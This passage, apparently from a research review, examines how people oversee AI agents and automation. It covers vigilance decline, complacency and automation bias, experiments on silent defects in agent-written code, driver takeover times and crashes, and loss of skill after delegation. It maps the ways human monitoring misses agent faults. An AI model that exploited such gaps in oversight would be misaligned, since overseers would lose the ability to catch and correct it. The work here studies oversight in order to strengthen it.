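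The rarity of faults probably matters too. As agents improve, an overseer who learns from experience will expect fewer faults and need stronger evidence before interrupting. The overseer could then catch a smaller share of faults even as total harm falls. This change in how the overseer interprets evidence is separate from complacency, in which the overseer checks less.

Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to monitoring agents for other reasons too. Most vigilance experiments use signals that disappear quickly. Broadbent concluded from the early research that detection does not decline over time when a signal stays in view. An agent's log normally remains on the screen, so someone who misses a line can read it later. People also usually watch an agent only briefly, since most turns of a coding agent end within a minute and then give the user something to read or type. A developer who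 spends an afternoon on such turns works in bursts rather than watching continuously for two hours. A long series of approval prompts is closer to the laboratory task because the user has to classify each prompt, and users may well catch a smaller share of problems as the series goes on.

The biggest difference is that nobody makes the overseer stay, and most of the agent users whom Pu and colleagues interviewed did not. The chance of noticing a fault in time is then a product of two terms:

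P(notice in time) = P(look in time) × P(recognise | look)

Vigilance research is mostly about how well people recognise faults when they are supposed to be looking throughout. In an invented example, an overseer looks in time for half of all faults and recognises 30% of those, and so catches 15%. If fading attention cuts recognition by a tenth, as in Mackworth's first half hour, the overseer catches 13.5%. If the overseer instead always looked in time but recognised faults no better, they would catch 30%. A fast agent with an illegible log could make recognition the greater problem, but in tasks that run for hours, overseers probably miss more faults because they aren't looking than because their attention fades.

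Because the log persists, an overseer's absence usually only delays the discovery of a fault. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment and the overseer looks at regular intervals, the average delay before the next look is half the interval. That is about 43 seconds for Hart's debater, with 42 looks an hour, and 10 minutes for someone who checks an agent every 20 minutes. In 10 minutes, the agent may do a lot of further work that relies on its mistake. A glance could be enough with Hart's display, which showed the vehicles and targets on a map, but an overseer who returns to an agent after 20 minutes may have several hundred lines to read, with only the agent's summary as a guide to which ones matter.

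## Why do people check less after automation has worked well?

An overseer who comes back to several hundred new lines of code may not read them, even when rested and alert. Before running their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The same person described handing the work over as a choice, so "mindless" may be too harsh.

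Psychologists call it complacency when someone checks automation less than its risk of failure warrants. This differs from the vigilance decrement, in which people keep trying to watch but detect less over time. A complacent person has decided, knowingly or not, that checking isn't worth the trouble, and might well spot the fault if they looked. A rest break may help a tired observer, but it gives a complacent one no new reason to check. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* associates complacency with very reliable machines. Operators whose system fails once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

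In automation bias, a closely related problem, people rely on the automation's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. This leads to errors of omission, as when a developer overlooks a bug because no test failed, and errors of commission, as when a developer deletes a file that the agent has wrongly described as unused. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automated tests of individual functions). A developer who does both could miss that an agent has built infinite scroll instead of pagination, if the agent called it pagination in its plan and the code passed its tests.

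### Experiments with constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. It reports two experiments with 40 people on a flight simulator for personal computers. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first experiment in more detail.

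Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. The automation usually detected and corrected this. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and asked them to catch whatever it missed.

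For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels. The researchers expected constant reliability to encourage what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms an opinion of a device on first using it and never revises that opinion because the device keeps behaving the same way.

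The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block. In every later block, people with varying automation caught more of the faults that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment. The constant group then improved, but its detection rate was still lower than the other group's.

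Among people whose automation had constant reliability, those whose system caught 87.5% of faults and those whose system caught 56.25% did not differ significantly in how well they caught the rest. The worse system missed seven faults every ten minutes, compared with two for the better one, so its users had plenty of evidence that it needed watching. Perhaps people checked less because the automation was predictable, even when it was consistently poor. But 24 people divided into four subgroups are too few to rule out a real difference.

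In the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to supervise detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Competition for attention is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. Experts are prone to both. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams.

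Most of the agent users Pu and colleagues interviewed switched to other work while they waited, so the main condition for complacency is probably present much of the time.

### When is checking less the right decision?

Someone who misses a fault has not necessarily been complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some faults, because they can't look everywhere at once. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often. To call someone complacent without that evidence is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", according to a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The cause may instead be a badly designed system.

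*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this calculation for a flight simulation of the same kind. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looks for the one with the lowest penalty. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. However, they became more efficient over time, whereas they should have become less efficient if the automation's good record had been making them complacent.

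In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Reliability does matter in the simpler case of an overseer deciding whether to check one piece of work. The check pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of an error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose 1% of an agent's edits contain an error, and a check catches half of the errors and takes $2 worth of the overseer's time. If an error would cost $200, the check saves $1 on average, and the overseer is right to skip it. If an error would cost $20,000, the check saves $100 on average and is well worth making.

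People seem to take the stakes into account. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said they would not use AI output directly in a high-priority task, while others readily accepted it when little depended on the result.

The rule assumes that an overseer who catches an error can put it right for nothing. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop that assumption in a mathematical model of a worker who can delegate tasks to AI. On finding an error, the worker has to redo the task, which takes effort and may not succeed. In the notation above, the check then pays if

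*p* × *d* × (*r* × *L* − *R*) > *c*

where *r* is the chance that the worker does the task correctly and *R* is the cost of redoing it. Take an invented case with a 10% error rate, a 50% chance of catching an error, a $200 loss and a $2 check. By the first rule, the check saves $10 and pays. If the worker has a 75% chance of redoing the task correctly, at a cost of $120, the check saves only $1.50 and no longer pays. People who would struggle to repair the work have less reason to look for faults in it.

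The worker and the employer may also lose different amounts from an error. Suppose it costs the employer $20,000 but the worker only the equivalent of $200 in trouble and embarrassment. At the original 1% error rate, the employer would want the worker to do the $2 check, but the worker would sensibly skip it. Huang and colleagues show that workers can check less than their employer wants for this reason, without any bias or misjudgement. Better AI can leave the employer worse off if it leads workers to delegate more than the employer would want.

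The model also predicts sudden changes in how much workers delegate. For a given amount of checking, a worker's gain is proportional to how much they delegate, so the best choice is normally to delegate everything or nothing. Two workers with almost the same skill at checking can therefore make opposite choices. The model assumes ideally rational workers, and real ones may change their habits more gradually.

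### How a run of successes can mislead

An overseer rarely knows the error rate and has to estimate it from experience. Suppose they start with no idea at all, and treat every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Weighting each possible error rate by that chance and taking the average gives the new estimate:

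∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The estimate is 50% before the agent has done anything, 10% after 8 successes and 1% after 98. A $2 check that catches half of all errors breaks even after 48 successes if an error would cost $200. If it would cost $20,000, the check breaks even only after 4,998.

It can be sensible to check an agent less as it builds a good record, if the stakes are low enough. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners do. They may have reasonably learned to trust it, become complacent, or both. We can't tell which from usage logs, because the logs don't record the true error rate or how much harm an error would have done.

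The calculation assumes that the next step resembles the earlier ones. Suppose an agent has correctly edited the wording of a web page 98 times and is now about to change the service that holds the user accounts. The 1% estimate comes from wording edits. The overseer has never seen the agent change this service, so applying the formula only to such changes gives an error rate of 50%. That is probably too pessimistic, since success at one task is some evidence of ability at another. But even at 5%, with $20,000 at stake, a check that catches half of all errors is worth $500, while an overseer who treats the step as another $200 wording edit will value the check at $1.

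People seem to overestimate how far success carries over from one kind of task to another. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw a respondent's answer to one question and predicted whether the same respondent would get another right. Their confidence matched the results better for human respondents than for language models. Both studies used much weaker systems than today's, so the size of the problem may have changed.

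Silent failures also distort the estimate, because an overseer counts a step as a success when nothing visibly goes wrong. In another invented case, an agent makes an error in 10% of steps, but only one error in five is visible. The overseer then sees errors in just 2% of steps and has a 67% chance of seeing none in the first 20. If they see none, they would estimate the error rate at 1/22, or about 4.5%, which is less than half the true rate. With more experience, the estimate would settle near 2% instead of approaching the true rate.

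Aerossurance describes a 2015 railway near miss in England that involved no automation but much the same reasoning. A team of track workers had walked back from a job without incident while trains were still running, and they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. But even dangerous walks along a railway usually end without incident, so the first walk was weak evidence that the second would be safe.

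The rule for when a check is worth the effort also leaves out what the overseer learns from checking. If the company behind an agent replaces the underlying model, the error rate may change, and someone who has stopped checking will find out only when something visibly breaks. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the agent's record suggests that catching errors alone would not justify the effort.

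### Silent defects in an AI agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, is one of the few to test how people check an AI agent after it has succeeded or failed. Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the automated checks, and one with an obvious defect that failed them and had a comment explaining the problem. The order varied between participants. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

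Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They checked about as often in both rounds, going beyond the required checks in about 91% of these tasks. In the second round, more of them recognised the defect, and their tests also seemed better targeted. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, whereas rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

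Participants did no worse in the second round, although they should have if people simply became more complacent with each task. This may be because they had just seen which of their solutions had failed. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. People who use agents at work, by contrast, seldom get a report on the faults they missed.

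Participants' confidence barely fell after they saw the results, and it stayed high even when they missed the defect. On silent-defect tasks, it averaged 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the defect, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects.

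The experiment also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. One interviewee had said that an article invented by an AI "snapped me out of it". Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after the obvious one, but in 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. A single success seems to have undone the effect of the failure.

The paper calls this result suggestive. The evidence is limited because the 11 tasks came from only six people and the silent defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another, although the difference between 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 remained significant after an adjustment for difficulty.

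The drop to 9% is also larger than it should be if the extra care had merely worn off. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the obvious one, so the rate should have returned to roughly that level. Chance, or something about those six people, probably accounts for part of the drop. The counts are slightly inconsistent, too. The paper gives an overall rate of 40% after an obvious failure, which would be 14 of 35 tasks, but the separate counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. One more fix among the 11 tasks would double the 9%.

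Participants reviewed edits that the agent had already finished, so the experiment does not show whether they would have interrupted it in time. Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency when other work competes for a person's attention, and these participants had no other work. People who do might check less. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious.

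## How quickly and how well do drivers take back control?

A driver whose automated car is heading for a stationary vehicle has only a few seconds to respond, unlike a developer, who can review an agent's finished edits at leisure. Researchers have measured what drivers do in those seconds.

In the standard experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and lets the automation drive, usually while doing a side task. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 such studies. The most common side task was a game, and some experimenters encouraged volunteers to prioritize the side task. After a while the automation meets something it cannot handle, such as a crashed car in its lane. In some experiments it issues a takeover request, such as a chime and a dashboard message. In others it gives no warning, and the driver has to notice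 the problem.

Takeover time starts at the request to take over, or when the danger comes into view if there is no request, and ends at the driver's first action. Researchers often define that action as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of its range. The time budget starts at the same moment but ends when the car would crash or reach another limit of the automation. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by how hard the driver braked or swerved, how close the car came to a collision, and whether it crashed. We know more about how quickly drivers respond than about how well, because all 36 studies reported takeover times but only nine reported how close the cars came to colliding and eight reported crash rates.

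Engineers grade car automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and this research concerns two of the levels:

- At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being asked.
- At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it.

Soares and colleagues point out that the two levels may use much the same technology and can differ simply in who accepts responsibility.

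### How long do drivers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

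To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Side task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |
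| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The figure for sound and vibration is less certain than the others because it comes from five or fewer studies. The estimated effect of a handheld device also depends on the method of analysis. In a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the studies, holding a device added only about 0.6 seconds in an urgent situation.

Drivers take longest when they have the most time, so takeover time depends on more than how fast they can react. A sensible driver with 30 seconds to take over may first put down the phone, adjust the seat and check the mirrors. Reactions slow with age, but age had no clear effect on takeover time, even though some studies compared people around 20 with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times largely reflect drivers' motivation, and that an older driver may choose to respond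 promptly when a younger one would wait.

Because drivers take over faster the second time, many experiments may underestimate how long an unprepared driver needs. They ask each person to take over several times, so most of their measurements come from people who already know that something will go wrong. Also, only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

### Why the average is a poor guide to the time budget

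If a car gave drivers only the average takeover time, many would respond too late. Some drivers are much slower than average, so the distribution of takeover times has a long right tail. This tail gets longer as the average rises. Across 397 conditions in Zhang and colleagues' data, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82.

In an invented example, takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 42% of drivers need more than 3 seconds, 95% respond within 5.3 seconds, and 99% respond within 6.8 seconds.

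If a more distracting task doubles the mean to 6 seconds and the standard deviation doubles with it, every point on the curve doubles. It then takes 13.6 seconds for 99% of drivers to respond. The average driver needs 3 seconds more, but the car has to allow almost 7 seconds more. As long as the standard deviation stays at 40% of the mean, the time needed for 99% of drivers is about 2.3 times the mean.

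Even this allows only for the first movement of the wheel or pedal, and the driver still has to get round the obstacle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, therefore divide the time budget in two:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

They estimated the buffer from ten studies that had recommended a time budget. Drivers in these studies took 2.65 seconds to respond on average, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds. Across the 11 studies they tabulated, the recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Even 15 seconds may be too low, because the budgets researchers test limit what they can recommend. In eight of the 11, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested.

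Designers can give drivers more time by requesting a takeover earlier, although drivers use up some of the extra time by responding more slowly. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, found that takeover time rises by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second of time budget. If the request comes ten seconds earlier, the average driver takes 2.7 seconds longer to respond and still gains 7.3 seconds. But Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They recommend adjusting the budget to the driver and the situation, which requires the car to predict how long the driver will need. A prediction that is right on average would still give the slowest drivers too little time, so the budget also needs a buffer for prediction errors.

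Published averages can also omit the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the averages too low, and they advise against using their results to set a safe time budget.

This omission matters most for silent failures, in which the car gives no warning. For example, the car may follow the wrong lane markings without being able to detect the error. McDonald and colleagues list silent failures among the factors that significantly affect takeover time. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers took over only about half a second sooner on average when they received a request, but that comparison leaves out drivers who did nothing without a request and would have responded to one.

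### A quick response is not the same as control

A driver can grab the wheel quickly without understanding what is happening. According to Liang and colleagues, two studies found that the time drivers take to get physically ready, for instance by putting their hands on the wheel, hardly varies between situations. This reaction may be mostly reflex. The time before a driver deliberately steers or brakes varies much more.

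Drivers who have less time to take over respond faster but control the car less well. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.1 seconds to respond when given 5 seconds to take over, and 2.9 seconds when given 7. McDonald and colleagues report that having less time leads to harsher braking and swerving, less steady steering and more crashes. Even the drivers given 7 seconds in Gold's experiment had a poor grasp of the traffic around them, although they had more than 4 seconds left, on average, after responding.

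Researchers do not agree on what a good takeover is. One common measure is the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre, meaning how soon the car would hit the obstacle if both kept their current speeds. A longer time does not always mean a better takeover, because a driver can achieve it by slamming on the brakes, which is uncomfortable and could be dangerous with another car close behind.

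Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first movement, so it misses the rest of the recovery, when the driver looks around, sees how the car responds and corrects the steering or braking. Simulator studies have found that people drive worse for a while after automation ends, with slower responses and rougher avoidance manoeuvres. According to *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, the problem seems to get worse with longer periods of automation, although it is less clear how far this applies to real roads.

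### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still crashed

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers avoid an obstacle when they have their eyes on it and both hands on the wheel, using a real car on a Swedish test track. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed the video of the experiment's 76 drivers in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

Each participant supervised what seemed to be a very reliable automated Volvo for 30 minutes, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. The Volvo followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h until that vehicle suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a garbage bag or a stationary car that was really a balloon. The Volvo neither braked nor gave any warning, so the participant had to steer or brake.

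Participants had about 11 seconds from when the object first came into view over a crest. The vehicle in front then hid the object from about 8 seconds away until about 3 seconds were left. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the automation had limits, that objects in the lane might require them to act, and that they could steer or brake at any time. Sixty of the 76 had received this information in detailed classroom training.

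Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road in the last two seconds. Among the 21 who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, almost half never steered, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act.

Almost the same proportion of drivers hit the bag (13 of 46) as hit the car (8 of 30), so even if some thought a bag was not worth avoiding, that can't be the main reason they hit it.

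The researchers required 30 of the participants to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of them crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to take their hands off (26%). At the start of the filmed episode, 28 of the 30 had their hands on the wheel, so at least seven of the nine who crashed did too. A moderate benefit from keeping hands on the wheel could go undetected in groups of this size, but there was no sign of one in how quickly people steered either.

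### What reminders changed

All drivers received a reminder, such as "Stay attentive! Look ahead", if they looked away from the road for long or repeatedly. If they ignored it, the next reminder added signals such as a sound or a red icon. Drivers in the hands-on group also saw a message after taking their hands off the wheel for 5 seconds, and heard a sound as well after 10.

The hands-on rule and its reminders clearly affected where drivers put their hands, but did not make them steer earlier. Among 60 participants with the same training, the typical driver with the rule started to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the typical driver without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

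The effect of the attention reminders is harder to judge, because the experiment had no group without them. They may have kept some drivers looking at the road who would otherwise have looked elsewhere. But 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead in the half hour before the obstacle appeared, and drivers who responded slowly to the reminders were also more likely to crash. A reminder can also get a driver to look back at the road without changing what they expect the car to do.

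What drivers expected the car to do seems to have mattered more than when they noticed the object. Of the 46 participants who afterwards reported high trust in the car to handle the situation, 21 had crashed. None of the other 30 had. Both groups first looked surprised at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the typical low-trust driver steered with 1.9 seconds left, and the typical high-trust driver with 1.1. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds between them.

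Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows in the driver's eye. A driver who does not expect the car to react will steer when the image starts to grow quickly. A driver who expects the automation to brake will wait longer, because they would also see the obstacle getting closer just before the automation braked. By the time it is obvious that the car will not act, there may be too little time to steer.

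Drivers still had good reason to steer rather than wait, even if they were 99% sure that the car would act, because steering round an object on an empty track has almost no downside. Most of those who crashed probably never weighed this up, since 77% of them said they either did not realise they had to act or realised too late.

The trust ratings may be unreliable because participants gave them after the event, and someone who had just hit a balloon car might well remember having trusted the automation. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object, so trust alone was not enough to cause a crash. These drivers seem to have noticed the object earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference did not pass the researchers' strict statistical test. Participants may also have felt safe because they were on a test track with a member of the research team in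 the back seat.

Keeping hands on the wheel may help more with other failures, such as when a car drifts out of its lane without warning. In an experiment on such drifts cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers intervened more successfully if the car required them to hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road. Drivers holding the wheel can feel a sideways drift, but a stationary object straight ahead does not move the wheel.

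*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual and automated driving in a simulator experiment. People made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when automation was driving. When they drove manually, most of them acted before the hazard became urgent.

### Crashes on public roads

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found a similar pattern in real traffic. Its report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two 2024 collisions, one in San Antonio, Texas, and one in Philadelphia. In both, a Ford using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road, as at Level 2.

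In San Antonio, the Ford hit a stopped Honda. A witness told the NTSB that she had changed lanes to avoid the Honda and later saw the crash in her mirror, so at least one driver on the same road could see the danger in time. In Philadelphia, the NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, that cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and that the driver was distracted, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. At its meeting on March 31, 2026, the NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance had contributed to both crashes and called for standard performance requirements for such systems.

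We can't tell from these cases how often drivers fail to take over, because nobody investigates the occasions when a driver brakes and carries on. The Philadelphia driver might have crashed even without automation. But the two collisions show that the kind of failure seen on the Swedish track can also happen in traffic.

A crash during automated driving is also not always a failed takeover. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB reported in July that he or she had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating other crashes, in which Tesla's system did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor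 visibility. Those are closer to silent failures.

### How much of this applies to AI agents?

Someone overseeing an AI agent is in a similar position to a Level 2 driver, because the agent can't ask for help with a mistake it hasn't detected. Yet most of the agent users Pu and colleagues interviewed turned to other work, as if they were Level 3 drivers. Takeover times measured after a request are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an overseer will respond to an agent that has misread its instructions.

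Expectation probably affects overseers of AI agents too. An overseer may see an agent start to change a live database and do nothing because they assume it has made a backup, much like the drivers who watched the obstacle approach and expected the automation to deal with it. Warning overseers that agents make mistakes may not be enough, since the drivers had received similar warnings.

The slowest responses are likely to take much longer with agents than with cars, because an overseer may be at lunch or asleep. Suppose an overseer answers an agent's alert after one minute in 80% of cases, after 20 minutes in 15%, and after eight hours in 5%. The average is about 28 minutes, and 24 of those come from the slowest 5%. A 28-minute countdown would run out before the overseer answered in 5% of cases, and so would a two-hour countdown.

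Level 4 cars deal with this by stopping in a safe place if the driver does not take over. An agent can often similarly pause until somebody answers. Pausing removes the need for a time budget if the agent has recognised the problem and waiting does no harm, but it does not help with a silent failure.

The times measured for drivers, in seconds, do not apply to people overseeing AI agents. Drivers have to move their hands and feet, which Zhang and colleagues say can take longer than seeing and understanding the warning. An overseer can click a stop button immediately but may need half an hour to work out what the agent has done. The time budget can also be far shorter than in a car, or far longer. An agent can delete data with a single command before anyone has read the line in the log, while an error in a draft report may do no harm for days.

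Drivers can also see the problem more easily than people overseeing an AI agent. Almost anyone would recognize a stationary car in the lane as a danger, and it becomes more obvious as it gets closer, whereas a misread instruction does not become more obvious as the deadline approaches. However, an overseer can usually pause the agent, which a driver can't do with traffic.

Finally, the people in these experiments already knew how to drive, so once they understood that they needed to act, they knew how to brake and steer. Someone who asks an agent to set up a login service because they don't know how may press stop in time but not know what to do next.

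## Can a person who has handed over a task still do it?

Even a developer who knows how to build a login service may be stuck after stopping an agent halfway through building one, because the agent did the work and the developer doesn't know what state it is in. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who hand a task to automation can lose track of the work within minutes, though a good briefing may fix that. The problem also includes loss of skill. Bainbridge argued that over time people may also lose the ability to do the task themselves, which takes practice to rebuild.

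### Losing track of the work

An influential 1995 experiment gave people an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored knowledge, to help with a navigation task. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. How well they understood it depended largely on how much control they had kept. People have to work out where everything is to choose a route themselves, but they can skip that step if they only watch the program choose.

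Later experiments compared different amounts of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes people perform worse when it fails. They compare this to felling trees, since a taller tree has farther to fall. The evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which uses rank correlations on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between the amount of automation and routine performance averaged 0.51 across 16 experiments. The correlation with performance after a breakdown, when people had to resume the task by hand, averaged −0.34 across nine. These figures measure how consistently performance rose or fell with more automation, not by how much.

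Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Breakdowns seemed to harm performance most when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a computer still has to think about the patient to choose a treatment, but may not if the computer chooses the treatment too. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the boundary's location is less certain than one would expect from such a strong correlation.

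AI agents are well past that line, because they choose actions and carry them out. One possible remedy is to automate less, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. But the meta-analysis found no level of automation low enough to bring benefits without some disadvantage when the automation failed.

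In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex work. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, mostly doing laboratory tasks they could learn in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four studies with military personnel, air traffic controllers or pilots, and added their own, in which licensed operators ran a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant. They found little sign of the trade-off. In the nuclear study, operators with more automation even understood the situation better.

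But only one of those five studies, the one with air traffic controllers, has a result for resuming the task by hand, so the other four tell us little about what happens after a breakdown. In that study, more automation made no difference to how people resumed the task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) then reported a nuclear simulator experiment designed to test the trade-off with expert operators. Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not a proper test, and *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) defended scepticism about the trade-off. Experts may well cope better than students, but hardly anyone has tested how well they resume a task by hand after a breakdown. Many people who use AI agents are also more like the students, since they have no training in supervising automation.

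### Losing the skill

The most widely discussed evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by about 8 percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly use AI perform without it.

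Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. This let Budzyń and colleagues compare unassisted examinations by the same 19 doctors before and after its introduction. All were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without the AI's help, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

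The later patients were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way, and points out that a general trend, a different mix of patients or the season could explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

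A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was no better or worse than their first, but this result is less certain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

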